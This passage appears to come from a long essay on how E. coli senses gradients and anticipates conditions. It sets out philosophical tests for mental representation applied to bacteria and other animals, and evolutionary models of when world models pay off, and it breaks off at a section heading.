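Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, asked how much information a perfect sensor could extract. The amount is limited because molecules reach the receptors at random. With the attractant aspartate at one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules arrive each second. A rise of 0.2% adds 240, but chance makes the count vary by about 350. A perfect counter would often misjudge a single run, but could do better by combining its counts over time.

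In 1977 Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this physical limit. But Mattingly and colleagues found that in shallow gradients the cells captured only about 1% of the available information, because the activity of CheA fluctuates slowly, independently of arriving molecules. In steeper gradients the figure rose to about 10%, although the cells counted no more accurately, because a perfect sensor has less of an advantage when the signal is strong.

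They suggest several reasons why evolution might have left so much noise. The cell has to sense many different chemicals over a wide range of concentrations, and a less noisy system might use too much energy. Bacteria migrating in groups also produce steep gradients, in which a poor sensor does well enough.

### The dispute over what one per cent means

Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, objects that losing information need not make a cell bad at finding food. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but it affects runs up and down the gradient alike. In the earlier example, noise might make individual runs up the gradient last 0.8 or 1.4 seconds. If they still average 1.1 seconds, and runs down still average 1 second, the cell gains the same 2 micrometres per pair of runs.

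Endres contrasts this with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose larger, slower cells are thought to compare concentrations across their bodies, estimate a direction and move that way. If the estimate is wrong, the cell goes the wrong way. In experiments, the accuracy of *Dictyostelium* depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise, while the speed at which *E. coli* climbs a gradient hardly changes over a wide range of concentrations.

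This argument shows that run-and-tumble swimming tolerates noise, but it doesn't rule out that noise slows the cell's climb. In Endres's formula, the strength of the cell's response to a given gradient is fixed. A cell with a quieter sensor could probably respond more strongly, and might then gain 5 micrometres per pair of runs instead of 2. In a second article, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), Endres reports that in Mattingly and colleagues' simulations, an ideal cell climbed a few times faster than a real one. So both sides may be right. Endres suggests varying the noise directly and measuring how fast the cells climb, which would be a better test than further arguments about efficiency.

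The dispute is about how well the cell measures one quantity, the rate at which the concentration is changing. On both accounts, the cell doesn't need to estimate the gradient's direction. If it used all the available information, it would follow the same rule more precisely but still have no information about where the food is.

### Prediction that evolution builds in

Bacteria also seem to predict much further ahead than a run. *E. coli*, for example, links warmth with low oxygen. When a mammal swallows the cell, warmth comes before low oxygen, so a cell that prepared for low oxygen as soon as it got warm would have a head start.

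Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested this by warming cells from 25°C to 37°C while keeping them well supplied with oxygen. The cells still turned down many of the genes they use to respire with oxygen. Across the genome, the response to warmth resembled the response to a loss of oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was only 0.11 with the response to salt stress and slightly negative with the response to ultraviolet light, so a general stress response is an unlikely explanation.

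To test whether the two responses were linked for some unavoidable chemical reason, Tagkopoulos and colleagues raised bacteria in conditions where the natural order was reversed, so that oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did. In fewer than 100 generations the bacteria grew over 50% faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase, and the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The link was therefore not chemically unavoidable. This doesn't prove that it evolved because of the gut, and the researchers accept that another feature of the bacterium's natural surroundings might explain it.

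In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported a similar case with two sugars. *E. coli* in the gut usually meets lactose before maltose, and lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on those for lactose. One would expect such a one-way link if the response to lactose were a prediction. The link had largely disappeared after about 500 generations with lactose and no maltose. Lactose no longer predicted anything in this experiment, unlike the cue in the temperature experiment, which had come to predict the opposite of what it did before.

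Later studies support the idea less strongly. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, tested seven sugars from different parts of the gut, and gene activity matched the predictions of anticipation in 67% of cases. *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses* reports that warming changes the activity of about 8% of the genome. Within an hour the changes favoured life with low oxygen and high acidity, but after four hours the cells were moving back towards using oxygen. Warming seems to trigger a preparation that the actual conditions then override.

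These predictions can have a fairly complicated structure. Tagkopoulos and colleagues simulated populations of cells with random networks of genes and proteins, in a world where food arrived shortly after either of two signals but not after both together. Networks evolved that produced the right response at the right time. In one run, fitness rose, fell back to a mediocre level and stayed there until a mutation duplicated a gene. The copy evolved a new function, and the network came to predict the food well. A lineage can therefore go a long time without improving and then improve quickly, even though each mutation changes the network only slightly.

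A bacterium responds to warmth as if oxygen were about to fall, even if it has never been warm before. Tagkopoulos and colleagues call this link between warmth and oxygen a form of associative learning, though Pavlov's dogs, unlike the bacterium, learned their association during their own lives. In the reversed conditions, cells with a weaker link left more descendants, so the population's prediction changed without any single cell having to revise it.

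To test whether single cells also revise it, experimenters could warm a cell several times within one generation, always with plenty of oxygen, and see whether its response to warmth fades. If it does, they would still have to rule out habituation of the kind found in *Stentor*.

A built-in prediction contains information about the world, and a cell that inherits it doesn't have to learn it from its own mistakes. But the prediction that low oxygen will follow warmth is about what will happen whatever the cell does, so it isn't a world model, and neither was Kelvin's tide predictor. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes internal clocks that some microbes use to prepare for sunrise, and these aren't world models for the same reason.

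### What the cell lacks

The rule for runs and tumbles does reflect one fact about the outcomes of actions: if conditions have been improving as the cell swims in one direction, they usually keep improving for a while if it continues. Evolution built this fact into the rule, and the cell's memory adds only the recent change in concentration.

The cell's memory doesn't store a place. If someone moved a cell from beside a crumb of food into clean water a millimetre away, it would tumble more for a while as its methylation fell, and then be in the same state as a cell that had never been near the crumb. If methylation took an hour to adjust instead of ten seconds, the cell would compare the present with a more distant past, but it would still have no record of the direction it had come from. Evolution would have to add a different kind of record to get from this mechanism to a rat's knowledge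 of a maze.

The cell also can't compare actions it hasn't tried. A tumble turns it in a random direction, and it can find out whether that direction is better only by swimming along it. A rat with a full model could work out where two corridors lead before entering either. In the bacterium, the level of CheY raises or lowers the chance of a tumble, and nothing in the pathway predicts and compares the results of two possible movements.

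The cell also cannot use its memory for another goal. A rat that has seen water while looking for food can return to the water when it gets thirsty. In the cell, methylation adjusts the activity of the receptors, and through them the motors, but it keeps no record of what else the cell passed on the way. If a cell that has climbed towards serine starts to run short of sugar, its record of serine levels cannot help it find sugar, and it has to search by running and tumbling again.

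## Philosophers' tests for representing the world, from 1981

The methylation of a bacterium's receptors tracks the recent concentration of food, much as a tree's rings track its age. Most philosophers require more than tracking before they call an inner state a representation. The state must stand for something in the world, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent that thing. A world model can misrepresent, as when a rat turns left for food that is no longer there. If nothing inside a bacterium could misrepresent the world, bacteria would differ in kind from agents with world models.

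A favourite test case among philosophers, which Fred Dretske made famous in 1986, is a bacterium with magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a cell that follows it north also swims down, away from surface water with too much oxygen for it. A bar magnet held above the water can make the cell swim up into the oxygen. Either the cell then has false information about where the safe water is, or the magnet has only turned it round.

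### Predicting a system as a believer

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will behave as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this third way is a believer in the fullest sense.

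The strategy works on clams and, to some extent, on thermostats. A clam that "believes" there is danger keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. Dennett limits the strategy with the example of the lectern he is speaking from. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay where it is, so the stance adds no power to predict.

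Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it works. The stance can seem to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every particle in a human body and so would never need to mention beliefs. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they miss the pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

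The intentional stance allows two interpretations of the magnetic bacterium. If the bacterium wants safe water and believes that the water lies along the field, it will follow the bar magnet upwards because of a false belief. If it just wants to follow the field, it will make the same movements without believing anything false. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may do equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is right.

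Dennett thinks that what a system's states represent becomes less ambiguous as the system gets richer. A thermostat's mechanism could equally control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about temperature. If an engineer gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would work unchanged in far fewer other settings, and its states would be more definitely about the heat in this room. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a system that really represents the world. He sees the difference as one of degree, though a very great one.

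This scale measures how closely a system fits its surroundings, and the machinery inside need not change as smoothly. Dennett considers the pattern in behaviour beyond doubt, but he finds the reasons for expecting a matching pattern in the brain good but not overwhelming. His main reason for expecting one is that complexity grows very quickly as designers add inputs. A table of responses to every combination of 100 yes-or-no sensors becomes 1,024 times longer with ten more sensors. A brain therefore needs some compact way of building many representations from a few parts. If rats have such a scheme and bacteria lack it, their machinery differs in kind even though Dennett's scale is smooth.

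### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought representations were real causes inside the head and only some creatures had them. As Silvers (1989) recounts in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, critics objected that without a principled way to tell which creatures had them, Fodor would have no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips. Fodor answered in 1986 with the paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations".

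His answer depends on which properties an organism can respond to. Some properties, such as the brightness of a light or the concentration of a chemical, figure in laws of nature. To detect one of these, an organism needs only a part whose state depends on the property by some law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains his example of a property that figures in no law, which is being a crumpled shirt. Crumpled shirts obey the laws of physics, but no law applies to crumpled shirts as such. A person can still notice one and remark on it. Fodor argued that only a system that can represent the property can do this, since no simple detector could pick it up.

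*Paramecium* responds to light, touch and chemicals, and the magnetic bacterium responds to the direction of a magnetic field. Both fail Fodor's test because these properties appear in laws of nature. On his account, the bar magnet doesn't mislead the bacterium, because the bacterium has no state that could be false. A rat that returns to where it found food yesterday has a better chance of passing, because the property of being yesterday's feeding place doesn't appear in any law of nature.

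But one can always redescribe such responses. A vending machine accepts pound coins and rejects foreign ones, although no law of nature is about pounds. An engineer would say that the machine really responds to weight, width and metal, but one could also say that a person who spots a crumpled shirt really responds to a very complicated pattern of light. Fodor could insist that the person responds to the shirt and the machine only to the metal, but he would first have to know which of them has representations, and that is what his test was supposed to establish. Silvers finds Fodor's arguments provocative, but judges that counterexamples leave them inconclusive.

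The two redescriptions do differ in length. Three measurements cover the coins, while nobody could list all the patterns of light a shirt might produce, and people recognise shirts crumpled in ways they have never seen. Dennett makes much the same point about the many ways of ordering shares. Fodor's line also becomes a matter of degree, because the range of patterns an animal treats alike can be anything from narrow to open-ended.

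### How a state can be wrong

Dretske based his account of representation on information, so he had to explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke in a forest means fire only if something is burning, so it can't mean fire falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difficulty with a brain state that dogs cause, and that a fox in poor light sometimes causes too. An account has to explain why the state represents "dog", which would make the response to the fox a mistake, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

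Part of Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and is wrong when it fails to indicate it. He used the magnetic bacteria to show that function alone doesn't determine what a state represents. If the function of magnetosomes is to indicate where the safe water is, they fail under the bar magnet. But their function could instead be to indicate the direction of the local field, which helped the cell's ancestors because safe water usually lay that way. On this second description, the magnetosomes work perfectly and the information is accurate, even though the cell swims to its death. Both descriptions explain equally well why the ancestors survived.

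Giving the cell a second sense doesn't help much. If it could also find safe water by taste, the state that steers it would no longer be tied to magnetism, but a sceptic could say that the state indicates "this field or that taste". Dretske answered this problem by appealing to learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs covers everything its inner state responds to, and the only constant over its lifetime is the thing itself.

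In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning a larger role. He argued that what a state represents can explain an animal's behavior only if the state gained its control over movement through learning, because of what it indicated. The bacterium inherited the link between its magnets and its direction of travel. What the magnets indicated helps explain why its ancestors survived, but not why this particular cell swims as it does.

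Dretske's requirement excludes the magnetic bacterium but perhaps not all single-celled organisms. If Beatrice Gelber's *Paramecium* really learned to approach a wire because it had found food there, some state in the cell acquired its function through learning. The cell would then pass Dretske's test but fail Fodor's. A rat that relies entirely on stored values would also pass, although it has no information about where its actions lead. Dretske's test therefore doesn't separate animals with world models from those without.

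The 1988 standard also distinguishes between animals that are alike inside. Two frogs could have identical circuits for snapping at flies, one inherited and the other acquired by practice. By this standard, what the circuit represents explains why the second frog snaps but not why the first one does, even though a biologist who examined both brains would find no corresponding difference. Someone who cares about how an animal came to behave as it does may accept this result, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the animal can do now.

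### Signals that describe and direct

In her 1989 paper "Biosemantics", Ruth Millikan argued that evolution alone can give a state its content. She thought one should look at what uses a signal rather than what causes it. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. On this view, the leopard call is true when running into a tree is the right thing to do for survival, whatever made the caller produce it.

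*Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes a passage in which Millikan uses Dretske's example of the bacteria. According to the lecture notes *PHL471*, a theory based on causes implies that magnetosomes indicate north, which is of no use to the cell. A theory based on use implies that they indicate the direction away from oxygen, because swimming along the field helped the cell's ancestors only when it took them away from oxygen. On this theory, a cell misdirected by the bar magnet has a false representation. Of the five accounts, only Millikan's clearly implies this.

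In a 1995 paper, Millikan added that the simplest signals describe and direct at once. The leopard call both indicates a leopard and sends the listener up a tree, without the listener separately deciding what to do. She called such signals "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Millikan can therefore credit a bacterium with representations and still leave a large gap between it and the rat. The bacterium's state is tied to one response, while a rat that remembers where the water is can go there, keep away or ignore it. The rat's memory is a decoupled representation, an inner state that tracks the world without being tied to one response.

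Real magnetic bacteria fit the story less well. In a letter called *Bacteria and magnets*, Ruth Rosin objects that they don't navigate at all, because the magnets merely push them along the field lines. If she is right, it is hard to identify one part that sends a signal and another that uses it. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* also reports that the cells look for a layer with the right amount of oxygen. In samples from a pond on Cape Cod between 2003 and 2005, researchers found many bacteria that swim towards magnetic south when oxygen is high. In the northern hemisphere that should take them towards the surface, so the standard account of what the magnets are for is at best incomplete.

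*E. coli* is a better example for Millikan. Experimenters can attract it with a harmless chemical that fits its aspartate receptors but provides no food. The receptors produce a signal, and the motors use it to keep the cell swimming straight. Swimming straight for longer helped the cell's ancestors when it led to something useful, so on Millikan's account the signal means roughly "things are getting better, keep going". With this chemical, "things are getting better" is false. For Fodor, the cell has only detected a chemical, and for Dretske, an inherited link has only done what it always does. For Dennett, one can call it a mistake if that helps to predict the cell's behavior, but it hardly helps anyone who knows the pathway.

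It is hard to tell from a state's function exactly what the state represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, by the philosopher Marc Artiga, calls this the indeterminacy problem for theories based on function. A frog that snaps at flies might represent a fly, some food or a small dark thing. Its ancestors benefited from snapping at all three, because in their pond these were usually the same object. Millikan's answer is that the state represents food, because food is what the frog's stomach needs. But the ancestors of *E. coli* also needed energy, growth and offspring, and it isn't obvious why the signal should be about any one of these.

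### Seeing a tilted coin as round

Tyler Burge thinks that Dretske and Millikan both confuse accuracy with usefulness. Endre Begby describes one of Burge's examples in his review of Burge's book *Origins of Objectivity* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An animal's alarm system might go off too often, and the false alarms might make the animal stronger and more agile. The system would then be inaccurate but useful. Millikan could answer that the system has two jobs, warning the animal and exercising it, and does the first badly. This seems a fair reply, but it requires a way to tell which job determines what the alarm represents, and so brings back the problem of the frog.

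Burge (2010), in *Origins of Perception*, proposes identifying which states represent by looking at how scientists explain them. One can describe almost anything as accurate or inaccurate. A planet's present state could count as a more or less accurate representation of its normal orbit, but saying so doesn't help astronomers explain anything. In Burge's view, explanations in vision science do require the notion of accuracy.

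For example, a round coin tilted by 60 degrees projects an ellipse onto the eye that is half as high as it is wide. An oval disc facing the viewer could project the same ellipse, so the pattern on the retina doesn't determine which of them is there. The visual system usually settles on the right one, and an illusion results when it settles on the wrong one. Vision scientists try to explain both outcomes by the same laws, so they have to treat the resulting state as something that can be right or wrong.

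A perceptual constancy is the ability to represent a feature as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. Seeing a coin as round from many angles is shape constancy, and there are also constancies for size, colour, distance and brightness. Burge conjectures that a sense is perceptual only if it includes at least one constancy. Without one, he says, there is only registration, in which a state correlates with something, is caused by it, and may have the biological function of correlating with it. The taste of salt is probably registration, since it depends quite directly on the salt on the tongue.

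Bacteria and *Paramecium* fail this test. A biologist can explain how they reach a source from the strength, location and sequence of the stimulation, without positing a state that is accurate or inaccurate. The bar magnet and the harmless attractant therefore cause no error. Bees and spiders pass, and in *Perception* (2014) Burge concludes that mind, in the sense of representation, begins with the arthropods, the group that includes both. His *Reply to Block* (2014) describes the first inputs to a perceptual system as registration too, so even in a perceiver, every glance at the coin starts as registration and then becomes representation.

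Burge acknowledges that the anatomy is continuous from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, but he thinks perception is a distinct kind because it is explained differently. The weak point in his view is perceptual constancy. Every sense filters out noise, and every organism gets used to things, so every organism responds in the same way to some range of different stimuli. Burge says these cases differ in kind from true constancies, but he declines to give a general and exact account of the difference.

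Begby argues this point using salmon, which cross thousands of miles of ocean and find their home stream largely by smell. Burge denies that they perceive the stream, because as far as anyone knows, no state in their sense of smell gives both the direction and the distance of anything. Begby replies that salmon pick out the smell of one stream from constantly changing mixtures, which looks like a constancy, though not one of place. Many salmon also wait for long periods on the way while the smell is still present, so they are not simply reacting to it. He sees no firm grounds in Burge's book for denying that salmon perceive the stream.

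### A bee's eye and a bacterium's receptors

Some of a bumblebee's colour constancy seems to arise in the retina, with almost no processing. Burge cites this as evidence that perception can occur without consciousness, but it is also a harder case for him, because it raises the question of how little processing a constancy needs.

Brightness is the simplest example. Suppose a petal reflects 60% of the light and the leaves around it reflect 20%. In sunlight of 1,000 units, the eye receives 600 from the petal and 200 from the leaves. In shade of 100 units, it receives 60 and 20. The ratio stays 3 to 1, so an eye that responds to the ratio will respond to the petal the same way in both. Colour constancy can work in a similar way, with a separate comparison for each type of light receptor.

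*E. coli* also responds to ratios. Around a small source that has leaked steadily for a long time, the concentration *c* at distance *r* is *A*/*r*, where *A* depends on the strength of the source. For a cell that swims at speed *v*, at an angle θ to the direct line to the source, the relative rate of change is

$$\frac{1}{c}\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{v\cos\theta}{r}$$

The strength *A* has cancelled out. A source ten times as strong multiplies every concentration by ten but does not change this signal, just as brighter sunlight does not change the ratio of a petal's brightness to a leaf's.

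The cell still lacks constancy for distance. A cell moving at 20 micrometres a second straight towards a source 1,000 micrometres away gets a rise of 2% a second. So does a cell 500 micrometres away moving at the same speed, 60 degrees off the direct line. The rise depends on both distance and direction, so it doesn't specify either. But the bee's ratio is ambiguous too, because a duller petal that reflects 30% of the light, among darker leaves that reflect 10%, also gives 3 to 1. Burge would presumably say that if a bee took the two petals to be the same, it misperceived one of them. It isn't clear why we can't say the same of the cell.

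Burge could answer that a bee has many constancies, which together pick out an object at a distance, and that scientists need the idea of accuracy to explain how these constancies fit together. That is plausible for a bee landing on a flower, but much less so for a single comparison in the retina, which scientists can explain entirely in terms of stimulation. So Burge's line has at least one borderline case, at the point where he thinks perception begins.

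The other lines also have borderline cases. Dretske's is blurred during an animal's first few lessons, when a state has only a little control over movement. Millikan's is blurred across generations. In Tagkopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the bacteria's inherited link between warmth and low oxygen gradually faded once warmth no longer came before a drop in oxygen. By Millikan's standard, the first cells had a false representation and the last had mostly lost it, but no generation stands out as the one in which warmth stopped representing low oxygen.

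The distinctions still hold. Seeing a tilted coin as round is a clear case of perception, and tasting salt is a fairly clear case of registration. But the bee example weakens the idea that perception began with a new component. Receptors that adjust to the background are very old, and the first perceptual constancy may have been the same mechanism applied to light from a distant surface.

The five philosophers disagree about an ordinary bacterium following an ordinary gradient, not just about borderline cases. Millikan considers this a clear case of representation, while Fodor and Burge think it clearly isn't one. More facts about the cell are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because all five could accept the same account of the whole pathway from receptor to motor. They use the word "representation" for different purposes: Dennett to predict behaviour, Millikan to say what a signal is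 for, and Burge to mark off the subject matter of perceptual psychology.

### Models without perception

A test for representation is not necessarily a test for world models, as navigation shows. Burge argues that path integration often involves no representation of space. An ant may register only the effort of each step and the strain in its joints, and combine them by a fixed calculation. The result corresponds to a distance and a direction, but he thinks this correspondence isn't enough for representation. In his view, the whole system represents space only if perception supplies the inputs.

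Yet an ant that finds new routes by subtracting stored vectors has a narrow world model, as would a bee that did the same, whether or not any perception went into it. Conversely, a spider may see accurately how far away a fly is but always respond to flies in the same way. Its perception can be wrong, but it need not specify what would happen if the spider did something else. An experimenter could test for perception by changing how the fly looks from where the spider sits, but to test for a world model would have to block the spider's usual route to the fly and see whether it sets off on another.

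## Why natural selection would favour models, and in what steps, from 1995

Sensing the world uses energy, and a world model uses more. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024, *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*). Natural selection should therefore favour a world model only where it improves an animal's choices enough to outweigh the extra energy it uses. Models can evolve gradually if every small addition meets this condition. But if the first parts are useless without the rest, a lineage may go without a model for a very long time and then acquire one fairly quickly.

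### Four kinds of creature

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett distinguished four kinds of creature by how they find out which actions work. Suppose each comes to a river with crocodiles in it.

Genes fix a Darwinian creature's responses, including whether it crosses the water or keeps away. Only the population improves, because the crocodiles eat those that cross. A Skinnerian creature, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries various actions and repeats those that bring a reward. It can adapt within its own lifetime, but it has to survive an attack to learn from it. Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) remark in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* that trial and error easily turns into "trial and death" in life-and-death situations.

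A Popperian creature tests actions in an inner model and carries out only those that turn out well there. If it has seen a crocodile slide into the water upstream, it can work out that crossing is dangerous without trying it. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that foresight lets our hypotheses die in our stead. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses tools from its culture, especially words. It can read a warning sign and so benefit from the mistakes of people it never met.

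A Popperian creature has a world model in the deliberative sense, and psychologists would call its choices model-based. It has an inner test that a Skinnerian creature lacks, which looks like a difference in kind, but Dennett set a low threshold for having one. He thought that fish and even many invertebrates use what they know to sort their options before acting. An animal that rules out one dangerous action and tries the others at random already does a little of this, so Popperian creatures include some with very small models. Dennett's scheme also lists capacities without explaining when the benefits of an inner test would outweigh its drawbacks.

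### When a cue is worth following

Godfrey-Smith offered a more general explanation in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). His environmental complexity thesis is that cognition exists to help an agent cope with a complex environment, one whose different states call for different actions. Comparing payoffs shows when coping this way is worthwhile.

Suppose a pond animal's food is at the surface on 60% of days and at the bottom on the rest. An animal that always goes to the surface succeeds 60% of the time. Another animal chooses by a cue, such as the temperature of the water, which is right with probability *r*. If sensing the cue costs 0.05 of a successful day, the second animal does better when

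$$r - 0.05 > 0.60$$

so the cue has to be right more than 65% of the time. A cue that is right 63% of the time would bring in more food, but not enough to pay for the sense.

Now suppose the cue is right 70% of the time, so following it gives a payoff of 0.65, and the climate slowly changes so that the food is at the surface more often. The animal that follows the cue is ahead by 0.01 when the food is there on 64% of days, but behind by 0.01 when it is there on 66%. A smooth change in the world has switched which strategy natural selection favours. The animals may change much more slowly, because such a small advantage takes many generations to have an effect.

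Half-measures can be worse than either strategy. If food is at the surface on 60% of days, and an animal pays the full cost of the sense but follows the cue on only a share *q* of days, its payoff is

$$0.60 + 0.10q - 0.05$$

An animal with the sense does better than one without it only if *q* is more than one half. A lineage that had to start with a small *q* would therefore be worse off after its first steps. If the sense organ also started small, with drawbacks in proportion to its use, every step would help. So whether a lineage can reach the same final advantage gradually depends on how large the drawbacks are at the start.

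Turner and colleagues studied these first steps using a jellyfish as their example. Its ancestors cannot detect predators and swim briskly all the time, which is safe but tiring. A mutant that responds to touch can rest when nothing seems to be near, at the risk of resting beside a predator. It does better than its ancestors if

$$G(1-f) - Lm > \text{the cost of the sense}$$

where *f* is the share of safe moments in which it flees anyway and *m* is the share of predators it misses. *G* is what it would gain by resting whenever it was safe, and *L* is what it would lose by missing every predator.

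In one of their examples, *G* is 7.5 and *L* is 8.75. A mutant that makes each error 30% of the time gains 7.5 × 0.7 − 8.75 × 0.3, or about 2.6, and maintaining its sense takes away only about 0.2. If predators then become deadlier and *L* doubles to 17.5, the gain falls to zero. The sense is now a net loss, and constant swimming takes over again. But if the sense has already improved so that each error rate is 20%, the animal still gains 7.5 × 0.8 − 17.5 × 0.2 = 2.5, and selection favours an even better sense. Two lineages that differ only moderately can therefore evolve in opposite directions after the same change in their environment.

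Turner and colleagues also found that a poor sense can be useful if the animal flees at the faintest touch, because this makes the most harmful error less likely. That makes it easier for cognition to start gradually. But they count any use of information as cognition, which includes a bacterium following a gradient. The bacterium copes with a changing world without a world model, so a complex environment doesn't by itself explain why some animals have one. *The animal sensorimotor organization* objects that the thesis isn't enough to explain even how animal cognition began, because it starts with the environment rather than the organism. A jellyfish gains nothing by detecting a predator until it has muscles that can work together to carry it away.

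### From one cue to many uses

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny tried to explain the later steps. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) describes his sequence, which starts with a detection system that links one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs from the gust of air that a striking toad makes. Such a system works well in a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, a cue can have several possible causes, and a given thing doesn't always produce the same cue. Some environments are also hostile, because other organisms gain by misleading the animal. Some predators, for example, lure fireflies by copying their mating flashes.

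An animal in such an environment can do better by combining cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the warblers decide whether to throw an egg out by its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo. Suppose that each of three cues is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. A bird that goes with the majority is right with probability

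$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90$$

With two of these cues it would still be right only 80% of the time, because it would have to guess whenever they disagreed. So even when each addition is small, one can bring no benefit until the next is made.

The warbler uses all this information for one decision. Sterelny's next ingredient is response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in several ways. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it or carry on more watchfully, depending on its own condition. An animal with both robust tracking and response breadth has what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation.

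A world model needs information that the animal can use in many ways. A rat could not plan with the information that there is water on the left if that information could only ever make it turn left. But a model also needs information about where each action would lead, so an animal that can respond to a predator in many ways does not yet have a world model on that basis alone.

An animal must also value predicted outcomes to choose between them. Sterelny thought that natural selection seldom favoured elaborate preferences, because the inside of the body is transparent. Organs gain nothing by deceiving each other, so a lack of water can simply cause thirst, and thirst can drive the animal to drink. Spurrett replies that the body's transparency is limited, and that an animal with decoupled representations would gain by tracking how much different outcomes are worth. His second point seems right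 for an animal with a world model. Thirst makes a rat look for water, but it doesn't determine whether a nearby puddle beside a cat is better than a distant stream.

### How early the last step comes

A vervet monkey that recognises an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. Sterelny treats this as response breadth. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, points out that the monkey might instead have separate states for a distant eagle and a close one, each tied to a single response. It would then have finer perception, but its states would not be decoupled from specific responses.

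Papineau suggests calling a state decoupled if it leads to different actions when the animal wants different things. For example, seeing a fruit tree might lead a hot animal to sit in its shade and a hungry one to climb it. Frogs seem to fail this test, because they use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape from threats. Rats pass if they have learned which outcome an action brings and perform it only when they want that outcome. By this test, decoupled representations are probably much older than Sterelny conjectured. He proposed that they may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of each other's minds.

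In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2010) argues that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals and doesn't capture what is distinctive about belief. A worm, for example, might withdraw from a touch when it is full but stay where it is when it is hungry. The state that registers the touch is not tied to one response, yet few people would say that the worm has beliefs. If Christensen is right, the worm and the rat are both at the top of Sterelny's sequence, so it cannot explain the difference between them. In a thesis, Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against both Christensen and the complaint that detection systems are too simple to explain much of even the most basic behaviour.

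Another objection concerns errors. Sterelny argued that when a state is tied to one response, natural selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors, as long as those errors do little harm. A cockroach loses little by running from a harmless gust of air, but it may die if it ignores a toad. Once a state has many uses, no kind of error is always the less harmful one, so he expected selection to favour accuracy.

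Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, shows that the first half of this argument leaves out base rates (how common each state of the world is). He compares two mechanisms for detecting predators. The calm one misses 10% of predators and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe moments, while the jumpy one misses 5% of predators and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe moments. A correct response is worth 1, a false alarm 0.5 and a missed predator 0.1.

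| Mechanism | Payoff if predators are present 50% of the time | Payoff if predators are present 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Jumpy | 0.953 | 0.950 |

Missing a predator is much worse than a false alarm in both cases, but the jumpy mechanism does better only in the first. With these payoffs, the better mechanism changes when predators are present about 36% of the time. As in the pond, a gradual change in how common something is can change which mechanism does better.

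Autzen partly supports the second half. In his model of decoupled states, lowering one error rate without changing the other raises the payoff. But the same is true of states tied to one response, and the pressure for accuracy is stronger there, because an animal with decoupled states sometimes does something else anyway and so has less use for accurate information. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that every way of avoiding a predator has the same payoff, but the main advantage of a decoupled state is that it lets the animal hide or run, depending on which is better in the situation.

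### Planning by prey on land

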